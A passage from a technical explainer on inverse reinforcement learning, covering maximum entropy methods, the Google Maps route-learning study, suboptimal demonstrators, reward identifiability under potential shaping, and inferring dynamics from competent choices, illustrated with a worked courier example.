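or observed counts minus expected counts. If the demonstrator is late less often than the current weights predict, the learner lowers the weight on lateness. At the best fit the two are equal, so maximum entropy inherits the performance guarantee of feature matching.

When outcomes are uncertain, the learner needs the causal version, which counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. It fits the Boltzmann policy introduced earlier. With β = 1 and no discounting, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q and V come from the soft Bellman equation with w · φ(s, a) as the reward.

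Differentiating V with respect to the weights gives the average of the derivatives of Q, weighted by the policy's own action probabilities. Working back from the last step, that average is F(s), the feature counts the policy expects from state s onwards. The gradient of the log-probability of one logged action is therefore

φ(sₜ, aₜ) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) F(s′) − F(sₜ)

It is the features of this step plus the feature counts expected afterwards, minus the counts expected before the choice. When these terms are summed along a trajectory, the counts expected after one step cancel, on average, with those expected before the next, so the total is again the observed counts minus F(s₀), the counts expected from the start.

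The learner needs the dynamics P to compute Q and V, working backwards from the end of the task, and again to compute F by following the resulting policy forwards. It has to repeat both calculations whenever the weights change, so planning is the inner loop of the algorithm and usually the part that takes the most computation.

In the courier example, suppose the learner knows that p = 0.9 and D = 10, and must infer the delay penalty c. It starts at c = 0, which gives a predicted road share of 73%. The courier took the road on only 27% of the logged trips, so the first gradient step raises c by 0.46 times the step size. With a step size of 4, successive estimates are 1.85, 1.97 and 1.99, converging to 2. We can also solve for c directly, since a road share of 27% means an advantage of −1, and (1 − 0.9) × 10 − c = −1 gives c = 2.

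The estimate of c has a standard error of about 0.07 with a log of 1,000 trips and about 0.23 with a log of 100, assuming that p is exact. If the learner uses p = 0.91 while the courier acts on 0.9, the estimate falls to 1.9, and more data will not correct it. An error of one percentage point in the dynamics can therefore distort the estimate more than the sampling error from 1,000 trips.

The likelihood doesn't require a linear reward, so a neural network can replace w · φ. The learner then multiplies the difference between observed and expected visits to each state-action pair by the gradient of the network's reward for that pair. Gleave and Toyer contrast this approach with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which preserves uncertainty about the reward by keeping a probability for every candidate, but is hard to scale.

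### Routes in Google Maps

In road navigation, the dynamics are almost fully known. A driver who turns left at a junction ends up on the road to the left, and a map contains nearly all the transitions. The driver's reward is harder to write down because it combines time, distance, hills, safety, scenery and road quality.

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) treated the world's road network as a deterministic MDP with 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn, and the trip ends at the destination. The demonstrations were trips that users made over two weeks with navigation switched on, 110 million for training and 10 million for testing. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 segments.

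Learning a reward had a practical advantage over learning a policy. Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, so a policy table would need a separate entry for each one. The same reward per segment works for all destinations, so the team could compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route.

Training was harder, since standard maximum entropy requires planning over the whole network at every step. The method can also fail, because drivers can go round in circles and the number of possible routes therefore grows with their length. It works only if the probability of a route shrinks faster than the number of routes grows. If every junction offered three ways on with equal penalties, each segment's penalty would have to be more than about log 3, or 1.1. Below that, endless detours would take all the probability and the predicted driver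 would never arrive.

The team's solution, receding horizon inverse planning, models the driver as choosing noisily for the first H steps and then following the best route. With a very large H, it becomes the maximum entropy method, and smaller values reproduce older methods based on a single best route. With H = 10, it produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may also plan this way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

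They first compared three reward models, and a combination of two of them, in nine cities. Worldwide, the linear model had 3,900 parameters, the neural network had 144,000, and the "sparse" model had 360 million, one adjustment for each road connection. The table gives the share of car journeys for which the predicted route exactly matched the driver's.

| Method | Linear | Neural network | Sparse | Network and sparse |
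|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (H = 0) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian, single best estimate (H = 1) | 45.2% | 46.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 45.4% | 49.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 46.3% | 49.3% | 50.3% |

Choosing the fastest route matched 40.3% of journeys, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%. Among methods that treated choices as noisy, the algorithm made little difference. The best method beat the next best by 0.2 percentage points, barely distinguishable from chance, whereas adding the sparse model gained several points.

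The headline improvement of 16% to 24% in route quality is the relative gain in exact matches over the hand-tuned system. For cars worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, so the predicted route still differed from the driver's about half the time. The 24% gain was for mopeds and scooters, and it comes from the nine cities because the team had no worldwide data for these vehicles. Using trips made with navigation on is also somewhat circular, since many drivers were presumably following a route that Google Maps had suggested. Even so, the practical improvement is large, and in 2026 Rawat and Rust still described the work as the largest published application of the method they knew of.

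Some of the improvement came from compensating for map errors rather than from learning drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the sparse model cancelled the resulting penalty with a large positive adjustment. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where posts blocked the way, and the model gave that segment a large negative reward. The Spokane error was in the dynamics, but the model could correct it only by changing the reward. This works well for choosing routes, but if the same rewards were read as preferences, drivers would appear to strongly dislike a road that they couldn't use.

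### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Barnes and colleagues removed unusually long trips and trips with loops, but they expect some of the learned rewards still reflect poor routes. How much this matters depends on how a method handles mistakes.

Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. An optimal courier who sometimes takes each route must value both equally, so with p = 0.9 and D = 10 known, a road share of 27% would imply c = 1, half the true penalty. Feature matching copies the mistakes, so the learner earns 8.73, the same as the courier. Maximum entropy recovers c = 2. A learner that then plans without noise takes the bridge every time and earns 9, which outperforms the courier if the road trips really were mistakes.

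This works because the courier's mistakes are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. But people also repeat the same mistake, perhaps because nobody showed them a shortcut. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when an optimal demonstrator wouldn't do it. More data from people with the same habit will only strengthen this error.

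This method replaces the model of noise with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls below optimal. Someone specifies a number εₖ for each demonstrator k, and the learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's expected total reward is within εₖ of the best possible. With known dynamics, these conditions are again linear constraints.

In the courier example with p and D known, a courier who takes the road on 27% of trips loses an average of 0.27 per trip at the true penalty of 2. If the learner knows that the courier loses at most this much, c can be anywhere from 0.63 to 2. A second courier who takes the road on 5% of trips loses 0.05, and that limit narrows the range to between 0.95 and 2. Neither courier is optimal, and the learner still can't tell whether c is 1.2 or 1.9, but it knows nearly enough to choose a route. Always taking the bridge is optimal for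 any c above 1, and loses only 0.05 per trip if c is 0.95.

Kim and colleagues also measure success by how much the truly optimal behaviour could lose under the worst reward left in the set. They prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, provided the declared limits are correct. They also prove two bounds on the remaining loss. The first is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second can be small even when every demonstrator is poor, as long as they are poor in different places and their limits are tight. A wrong reward would then make at least one of them look worse than its limit permits, which rules that reward out.

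They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. With one demonstrator, the loss of the optimal behaviour was 0.389 under the reward inferred by their method and 0.564 under the maximum entropy reward. With 20 demonstrators, the losses were 0.043 and 0.550. The other 19 demonstrators barely improved the maximum entropy result because, at each portal, most of the data came from demonstrators who did not use it.

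A second test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. The score was how often the inferred reward ranked a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake. The new method scored 64% with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

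The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which had extra information in the form of a baseline policy that the researchers assume is much worse than the demonstrators. The method picks the reward from the set under which the demonstrators most outperform this baseline. The researchers also built the tests around demonstrators with complementary gaps, the situation the theory handles best.

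Outside a test, the limits are hard to set, because judging how far someone falls short of the best possible reward seems to require knowing the reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. Generous limits are safe but leave more rewards in the set. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. For example, if we assumed that the first courier loses at most 0.1 per trip, the learner would conclude that c is at most 1.37 and rule out the true value of 2.

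## Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Even a learner that knows the dynamics, has unlimited demonstrations and uses the right model of the demonstrator's noise can't work out the reward. It would know the exact probability of every action in every state, but many rewards produce exactly the same probabilities, as the count of unknowns showed.

### Potential shaping

The courier's reward can be split into parts: 0 for choosing the bridge, −2 for choosing the road and 10 for a delivery. With the bridge open 90% of the time, the routes are worth 9 and 8, as before. Suppose the reward for a delivery drops to 5, but the courier also receives 5 times the chance of delivery when choosing a route. Choosing the bridge then gives 4.5 and choosing the road gives −2 + 5 = 3. Including the reward for delivery, the routes are still worth 9 and 8, so the courier behaves exactly as before.

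This is an example of potential shaping, which moves reward between steps. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and any numbers will do. The new reward adds the discounted potential expected in the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the courier's case, Φ is 5 for the delivered state and 0 everywhere else, including after the job ends. To show that behaviour stays the same, guess that the new value of each state is V(s) − Φ(s) and put the guess into the soft Bellman equation:

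Q′(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The next-state potentials cancel, so the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The soft maximum also falls by Φ(s), which confirms the guess. The policy depends only on Q − V, which hasn't changed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) includes this result for the soft Q-function, and the same steps work for a strict maximiser.

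Ng, Harada and Russell studied potential shaping in 1999 as a safe way to give hints to a reinforcement learning agent. An agent that earns a bonus for every step towards a goal might learn to walk in circles and collect the bonus repeatedly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with potential shaping, single steps around a circle can still earn a bonus, but the discounted total of the bonuses is the same for every policy, so circling gains nothing. This makes shaping safe for training, but it also means that a learner trying to infer the reward from behaviour cannot detect the shaping.

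The proof works only if the P in the reward is the P the demonstrator faces. If the dynamics change to P̃ and the reward stays as it was, the potentials no longer cancel, and each action keeps an extra reward of

γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̃(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

Suppose the bridge deteriorates until it works half the time. Choosing it still pays an advance of 4.5, which was right for a bridge that delivered nine parcels in ten. The extra reward is (0.9 − 0.5) × 5 = 2, so the bridge seems to be worth 7 when it is really worth 5. Other potentials produce larger errors:

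| Potential of "delivered" | Bridge pays | Road pays | Delivery pays | Road share at p = 0.9 | Road share at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 | −12 | 20 | 27% | 99.9% |
| 0 (true reward) | 0 | −2 | 10 | 27% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 20 | 18 | 18 | −10 | 27% | 0.7% |

In the last row, delivering the parcel is a punishment, but the courier still behaves the same way at the original bridge. The row above it is the earlier shorthand R(s, a).

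The errors come from averaging over the next state. If the reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches, the shaping term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the courier gets the bridge's advance of 5 only when the parcel arrives. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this version is harmless under any dynamics. When the terms are summed along a trajectory, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no policy can affect, and a final term that shrinks to zero.

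However, rewards that depend on the next state have a further ambiguity, which *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls S′-redistribution. This means moving reward between the possible next states while keeping its average under the current dynamics the same. For example, if 90% of bridge trips end in delivery, a courier who gets 9 for every trip makes the same choices as one who gets 10 for a delivery and 0 for a failure.

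### The log of the policy as a reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward on state-action pairs that could lie behind a Boltzmann policy. The log of each action probability is β(Q − V). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The paper proves that any choice of v gives a reward that produces the policy and has v as its value function, and that no other reward produces that policy. The learner can therefore choose one number per state freely, which explains the ten unknowns left over in the earlier count for ten states. Any two of these rewards differ by potential shaping.

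The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives the reward R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). For the courier, that is −0.31 for the bridge, −1.31 for the road and 0 for a delivery. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly, whatever the dynamics. If no state has any future value, the soft maximum in each state is (1/β) log Σₐ π(a | s) = (1/β) log 1 = 0. The future value is therefore always zero, so P does not affect the optimal policy, which is the observed policy.

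A learner with the log-policy reward has no more information than one that cloned the policy. When the bridge's p drops to 0.5, the true reward gives the road an advantage of 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so the courier takes the road on 95% of trips and earns 7.9 on average. The log-policy reward still predicts that the courier will take the road on 27% of trips, and a learner that does so earns 5.8 on average.

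Maximum likelihood can't identify the true reward, because the log-policy reward already fits the demonstrations as well as any reward can. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to a 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who objected to forecasts that hold people's decision rules fixed while their circumstances change.

### Anchor actions and restricted rewards

Rawat and Rust count this ambiguity among the problems that economics and machine learning share. Economists often deal with it by choosing an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. If a₀ is the anchor, the formula above becomes

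v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) = R(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s)

The right-hand side is known, so this is one linear equation per state with one unknown per state. The system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1, and the learner can then compute every other reward from v. The anchor's reward can be unknown as long as it is the same in every state, because that leaves only a constant undetermined. Replacing a bus engine is a plausible anchor, since a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one.

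The anchor has to be right, though, and the demonstrations can't show whether it is. Suppose an analyst knows that the reward is 10 for a delivery, 0 for a failure and −2 for the road. The depot's value then comes out at 9.31 and the bridge's reward at 0, which is correct. Another analyst sets the rewards for delivery and failure to zero, as is the usual convention, and gets a reward function that fits the demonstrations just as well but predicts 27% however unreliable the bridge becomes.

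The learner can restrict the form of the whole reward function instead of fixing one action's reward. A formula with few parameters rules out most shaping, but the data may not determine even two parameters, as the earlier confusion over D and c showed.

Another common restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. An action can then matter only through where it leads, so comparing two actions in the same state gives

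(1/β) [log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s)] = γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a′)] v(s′)

If the actions lead to sufficiently varied states, these equations determine v up to a constant. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the opposite extreme, where every action leads to a state chosen uniformly at random. The reward in one state could be 10 higher than in all the others and the agent would still act at random, because no action makes that state more likely.

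The courier's two routes fall between these extremes. If the states are "on time", "late" and "failed", a single choice probability gives one equation for three rewards. The true rewards of 10, 8 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 1.11, 0 and 0, which predict a road share of 36% at p = 0.5. The restriction may also be false, for example if the courier finds the road tiring.

Behaviour reveals more about the reward when each action's outcome is certain or the task has a deadline. When outcomes are certain, the maximum entropy formula for trajectories applies, and Kim, Shiragur and colleagues use it to prove that behaviour reveals how much the agent prefers one whole trajectory to another from the same start. Dividing a trajectory's total reward among its steps is harder, but a deadline helps if the reward stays the same over time. The agent doesn't plan beyond the last step, so its choices there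 reveal the immediate rewards up to an unknown constant for each state. Its earlier choices can then determine those constants.

Cao and colleagues extend this result to uncertain outcomes. The extension requires a known final reward, actions with sufficiently varied effects, and some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. The last condition excludes someone who alternates between home and work whatever they do. Adding c to every reward at home and subtracting c/γ from every reward at work would not change that person's choices.

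If the reward can change over time, the learner can choose a separate reward value for every state at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, and then starts a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, though the demonstrator's real reward may have changed more often.

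### A second environment

The assumptions so far are about the reward. A learner can do without them if it can watch the same demonstrator under different dynamics. The courier takes the road on 27% of trips when p = 0.9 and on 95% when p = 0.5, so the road's advantage is −1 in one case and 3 in the other:

0.1D − c = −1 and 0.5D − c = 3

The only solution is D = 10 and c = 2. The log-policy reward also fails, because it predicts the same share at both bridges.

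Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two environments that share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount factors. It requires that the equation

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

holds for every state and action only if w or w̃ is constant, where the tildes mark the second environment. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant, provided that any single reward fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second change the reward in exactly the same way, neither policy can reveal the change. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 equations and only 20 unknowns, so such pairs are rare unless the environments have something in common.

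The courier's environments could easily have the same gap in success rate between the two routes. Suppose a storm lowers both rates by ten points, to 80% for the bridge and 90% for the road. The road's advantage is still 0.1D − c, so the courier again takes it on 27% of trips, and the learner gets no new information from the second environment.

A second environment helps little if it differs only slightly from the first. With 1,000 logged trips at p = 0.9 and another 1,000 at p = 0.5, the estimate of D has a standard error of about 0.4. If the second 1,000 trips are at p = 0.89 instead, the standard error is about 10, as large as D itself. Cao and colleagues warn that their equations may be too sensitive to small errors to be useful in practice, even when they have a unique solution.

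### Choosing where to watch

A learner that can choose the environments can avoid uninformative ones. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides the reward into a known part for the current task and an unknown part that the person applies to every task. For example, a car might be rewarded for parking, while its owner also cares about not boxing in the neighbours. Amin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally and that the unknown part depends only on the state.

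If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by binary search. In each state, it adds a task reward and lets the person choose between staying there forever and moving to a reference state that has zero reward. The person stays if the unknown reward plus the task reward is positive and leaves if it is negative, so each demonstration halves the range of possible values in every state. If the unknown rewards are between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.001, no matter how many states there are.

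In practice, the learner usually can't choose its tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues ask the person to demonstrate only when the learner's policy is worse than the person's own by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards, acts on the reward at its centre, and cuts the ellipsoid in half after each mistake. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner may never identify the reward, but it only needs to copy the first demonstration. The total number of mistakes is at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε), where d is the number of unknown reward parameters. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, this bound is more than 1,000, which is too high to be very reassuring for a practical task such as teaching a car to park.

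*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies a case between these two, in which the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. A robotics lab, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The learner first goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

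Villin and colleagues measure success by how much reward the learner loses in the worst environment on the list. After n rounds, this loss is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. The proof requires a reward that is linear in known features, a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β the learner knows, and a first phase that is long enough but takes at most half of the rounds. If acting well in an environment outside the list depends on a part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals, that environment can add an error that no number of demonstrations will remove.

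In one experiment, the learner chose among 100 random mazes. It often picked mazes where the goals were out of reach, because the demonstrator wandered at random in them, which showed that no other square was worth more than the rest. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. The headline claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. However, this version of the learner skipped the first phase, so the 1/n guarantee doesn't cover it. The version with a first phase needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

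A reward inferred from a single environment transferred poorly in a test on 1,000 unseen environments. The learners had seen 100 demonstrations, either from a varied list of ten environments or from only one of the ten. With the full list, the worst-case loss was 0.126 for active choice without the first phase, 0.136 for active choice with it, and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn. With one environment, the loss was 0.244 for inverse reinforcement learning, which was worse than the 0.200 for copying the policy by behavioural cloning. The problems were small, with 20 states, and active choice was only slightly better than taking turns when the environments on the list were all about equally different from one another.

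### Using the rewards that remain

Often the learner has no second environment and no credible anchor, and is left with a set of possible rewards. The simplest response is to report that set, or the range of answers it gives to a particular question. Suppose we know only that the potential of "delivered" in the table is between 0 and 10. The predicted road share at p = 0.5 is then between 27% and 95%. This range accurately reflects what we know, and it is wide enough to make watching the courier at a second bridge worthwhile.

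A learner may have to act even though many rewards fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into those that pick any reward that fits, those that plan for the worst one, and those that average over all of them. They consider the first kind too optimistic and the second potentially too cautious. Averaging also lets the learner plan only once. Because a policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, which they call the centroid.

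In the courier's case, if all potentials from 0 to 10 are equally likely, their average is 5. The table shows that the road then has an advantage of 1 at p = 0.5, so the learner should take it. A learner that minimises its worst-case loss should take the road on three trips in four. But if the potentials run from 0 to 20, the average is 10 and the bridge looks better. The set of potentials has no natural limits, so the answer depends on the limits somebody chooses.

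A popular cut-off limits rewards to between −1 and 1 and treats them all as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this choice favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any data. For example, if an action leads to a coin toss between the outcomes of two others, it is best less often than either of them. They instead choose limits that make every policy equally likely in advance, and derive a formula for the resulting centroid, which the learner can estimate from logged demonstrations. This removes one arbitrary preference, though I can't see why a real demonstrator's rewards should follow such a distribution.

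Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the set. If the town introduces a road toll that costs the courier 1 per trip, the road's advantage at the original bridge falls from −1 to −2 in every row of the table, and the road share falls to 12%. The same reasoning applies in any MDP. If two rewards differ by shaping, they still differ by the same shaping after we add a known amount to both, so they produce the same policy as long as the dynamics stay the same. They also produce the same policy if we double every reward, because doubled shaping is still shaping. Doubling only the payment for delivery can give different policies, because the size of that payment varies between rows.

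### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) think this assumption will always be at least partly false for people. In standard models, demonstrators discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, but psychologists find that people often depart from both assumptions. Skalse and Abate ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For each standard model, they derive the exact conditions under which a demonstrator can depart from it without misleading the learner.

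Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrink as the models improve. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a learner that is wrong about which options the demonstrator had can sometimes fail catastrophically.

In the courier example, the size of the error depends on the data. Suppose the courier takes the road at the second bridge two percentage points more often than the Boltzmann model predicts, perhaps out of habit. If that bridge works half the time, the estimate of D rises from 10 to about 11.4. If it works 89% of the time, the same difference raises the estimate to about 19.6.

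A unique solution can still be wrong. Suppose a courier, like many people, exaggerates small risks and treats a 10% chance of failure as 20%, but judges a 50% chance correctly. The road's advantage is then 0 at p = 0.9 and 3 at p = 0.5. A learner that assumes accurate judgement finds exactly one solution, D = 7.5 and c = 0.75. This solution fits the choices at both bridges perfectly, but its delay penalty, c, is less than half the true value. A third bridge that never closes would expose the error, because the learner would predict that the courier takes the road on 32% of trips, when the actual share would be 12%.

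The learner would then know that something in its model was wrong, but not what. It could try to infer the model of behaviour from the same data as the reward. But Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which prefers the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model will always have some degenerate combinations available. These explain the data without capturing what the person wants.

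## Reward known, dynamics unknown: inferring the world or the demonstrator's beliefs

Suppose a learner knows that the courier values a delivery at 10 and puts the delay by road at 2, but not how often the bridge is open. The learner may need the true rate to deliver parcels itself, or the courier's belief about that rate to predict the courier's route. The log contains evidence about both, and a method that confuses them will get one wrong.

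### Learning to act with less exploration

An agent that knows the reward can learn to act by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a demonstrator. The hard part is exploration. Rawat and Rust note that Q-learning is only sure to converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the bad ones. Other algorithms, such as E³, steer the agent towards states that its model describes poorly. In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005), Abbeel and Ng give the example of an autonomous helicopter, which could easily crash if it explored this way.

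They prove that a learner with a teacher's demonstration needs no deliberate exploration. A blog post about the paper, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, summarises the algorithm in four steps:

1. Record a person controlling the machine.
2. Build a model of the dynamics from all the data so far.
3. Find the best policy for that model.
4. Try the policy on the real machine. If it works well, stop. Otherwise, add the new data and go back to step 2.

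The demonstrations make the model accurate for the states and actions that the teacher uses often, so its estimate of the teacher's performance is about right. The learner's policy is the best one in the model, so its predicted performance is at least as good as the teacher's. If the real performance matches the prediction, the learner does about as well as the teacher or better. If it falls short, the policy must have reached states or actions where the model is wrong, and the failed trial provides data about them. The model has a limited number of these errors to correct, so the number of failures is also limited.

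Suppose the teacher always takes the road and earns 8. A learner that guesses the bridge works half the time will stay on the road, match the teacher and never discover that the bridge is worth 9. If it guesses 95% instead, it will try the bridge and soon learn from its own trips whether the guess was too high. The theorem guarantees only that the learner ends up doing about as well as the teacher or better, which is true in both cases.

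The guarantee covers MDPs with a finite number of states and continuous systems with linear dynamics. It also requires a lot of data, which *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) puts on the order of 1/ε³ trajectories from the teacher and 1/ε⁵ interactions with the environment, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many demonstrations and 32 times as many interactions. That paper's own method, for a learner that doesn't know the reward, adds an exploration bonus to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The theorem also doesn't make the helicopter safe, because a policy may look best only because the model is wrong, and the learner discovers this by flying the policy.

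Demonstrations also help when the reward is known but rare. If a task has ten steps and only one of four options is right at each step, random attempts will succeed about once in a million tries. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) added a small set of demonstrations to a deep reinforcement learning method. On simulated robot tasks such as stacking blocks, this made learning about ten times faster. The combined method also solved tasks that neither reinforcement learning nor behavioural cloning could solve alone, and the resulting policy often outperformed the demonstrator.

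### Inferring the real dynamics from competent choices

A learner with only a log can estimate P by counting transitions, but it has nothing to count for an action the demonstrator never took. The usual remedy is to add a small number to every count, which makes all next states equally likely after an untried action.

If the demonstrator is competent, though, avoiding an action is evidence about it. Suppose a courier who knows the bridge well and maximises reward always takes the road. The bridge can't be worth more than the road, so the learner can infer that 10p ≤ 8, and therefore p ≤ 0.8, without seeing any bridge trips.

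Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, turn this idea into a method for estimating the whole of P. They assume that in every state the demonstrator takes all the actions whose value is within ε of the best, and no others, and that the actions it avoids are at least ε worse than those it takes. The estimated dynamics must then satisfy two conditions in each state:

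Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≥ ε, if the demonstrator takes a and never takes a′

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)| ≤ ε, if the demonstrator takes both

Writing out the Q-functions turns the first condition into

R(s, a) − R(s, a′) + γ Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a′)] V(s′) ≥ ε

where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R_π is the value of the policy π. This resembles Ng and Russell's test for optimal behaviour, except that R is now known and P is not. The change makes the problem harder, because V also depends on P. The conditions are no longer linear, and the set of dynamics that satisfy them can have an awkward shape.

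Inverse Transition Learning gets round this by computing V from its previous estimate of P, which makes the conditions linear in the new estimate. It then solves a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimise Σ N(s, a, s′) [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)]²

Here N is the number of times a transition appears in the log, and P̂ is the estimate from counting. The solution is the dynamics closest to the counts that also explain the demonstrator's choices. The method repeats this step, keeping the earlier constraints, until the estimate satisfies the conditions when V is computed from that same estimate.

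The constraints can correct estimates from a small sample as well as fill gaps. Suppose the courier always takes the bridge, the learner knows that the road is reliable, and three of the five logged parcels arrived. Counting gives p = 0.6, but at that value the road would have been the better choice. With ε = 0.5, the bridge must be worth at least 8.5, so the programme raises p to 0.85, much closer to the true 0.9.

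The Bayesian version keeps a distribution over possible dynamics instead of one estimate. It starts with the distribution that the counts imply and removes all dynamics that violate the conditions. Nearly all randomly drawn samples would violate them, so Benac and colleagues use a sampler that bounces off the boundary of the permitted region. It still rejects between 20% and 60% of its samples.

Keeping a distribution is useful when the reward changes. For the courier who never uses the bridge, p is at most 0.7 when ε = 1. If every value of p was equally likely at first, every value up to 0.7 is equally likely now. If the delay penalty then rises to 4, the bridge becomes the better route when p is above 0.6. The learner's estimate of the chance of this is 14%, compared with 40% without the evidence from the courier's choices.

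Benac and colleagues tested both versions on a 5 by 5 grid where moves sometimes slip, on ten randomly generated worlds with 15 states each, and on hospital records. They compared both versions with counting and with a maximum entropy method, adapted from Herman and colleagues, that fits the dynamics to the logged transitions and choices together. The table shows the share of states in which a policy planned with the estimated dynamics chose a near-optimal action, first for the original reward and then for a new one.

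| Method | Grid | Grid, new reward | Random worlds | Random worlds, new reward | Intensive care | Intensive care, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 37% | 39% | 43% | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Maximum entropy | 65% | 50% | 54% | 46% | 56% | 68% |
| Inverse Transition Learning | 65% | 51% | 76% | 50% | 100% | 97% |
| Bayesian version | 78% | 64% | 75% | 38% | 100% | 90% |

Both versions easily beat counting on the original reward, but their advantage shrank when the reward changed, and in the random worlds the Bayesian version did worse than counting. On the grid, the simpler version was no more accurate than maximum entropy, but it took under a second, compared with about two minutes for maximum entropy and about four hours for the Bayesian version.

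The estimated dynamics improved much less than the choice of actions. On the grid, the simpler version's estimate was only about 3% closer to the true dynamics than the estimate from counting, and the Bayesian samples were further away. The learner seems to learn from the constraints which actions are good, but not much about where they lead. This makes sense because an inequality limits only the average value of an action's next states. That is enough to bound p in the courier's case, where there are only two outcomes, but with 15 states it leaves most of the probabilities undetermined.

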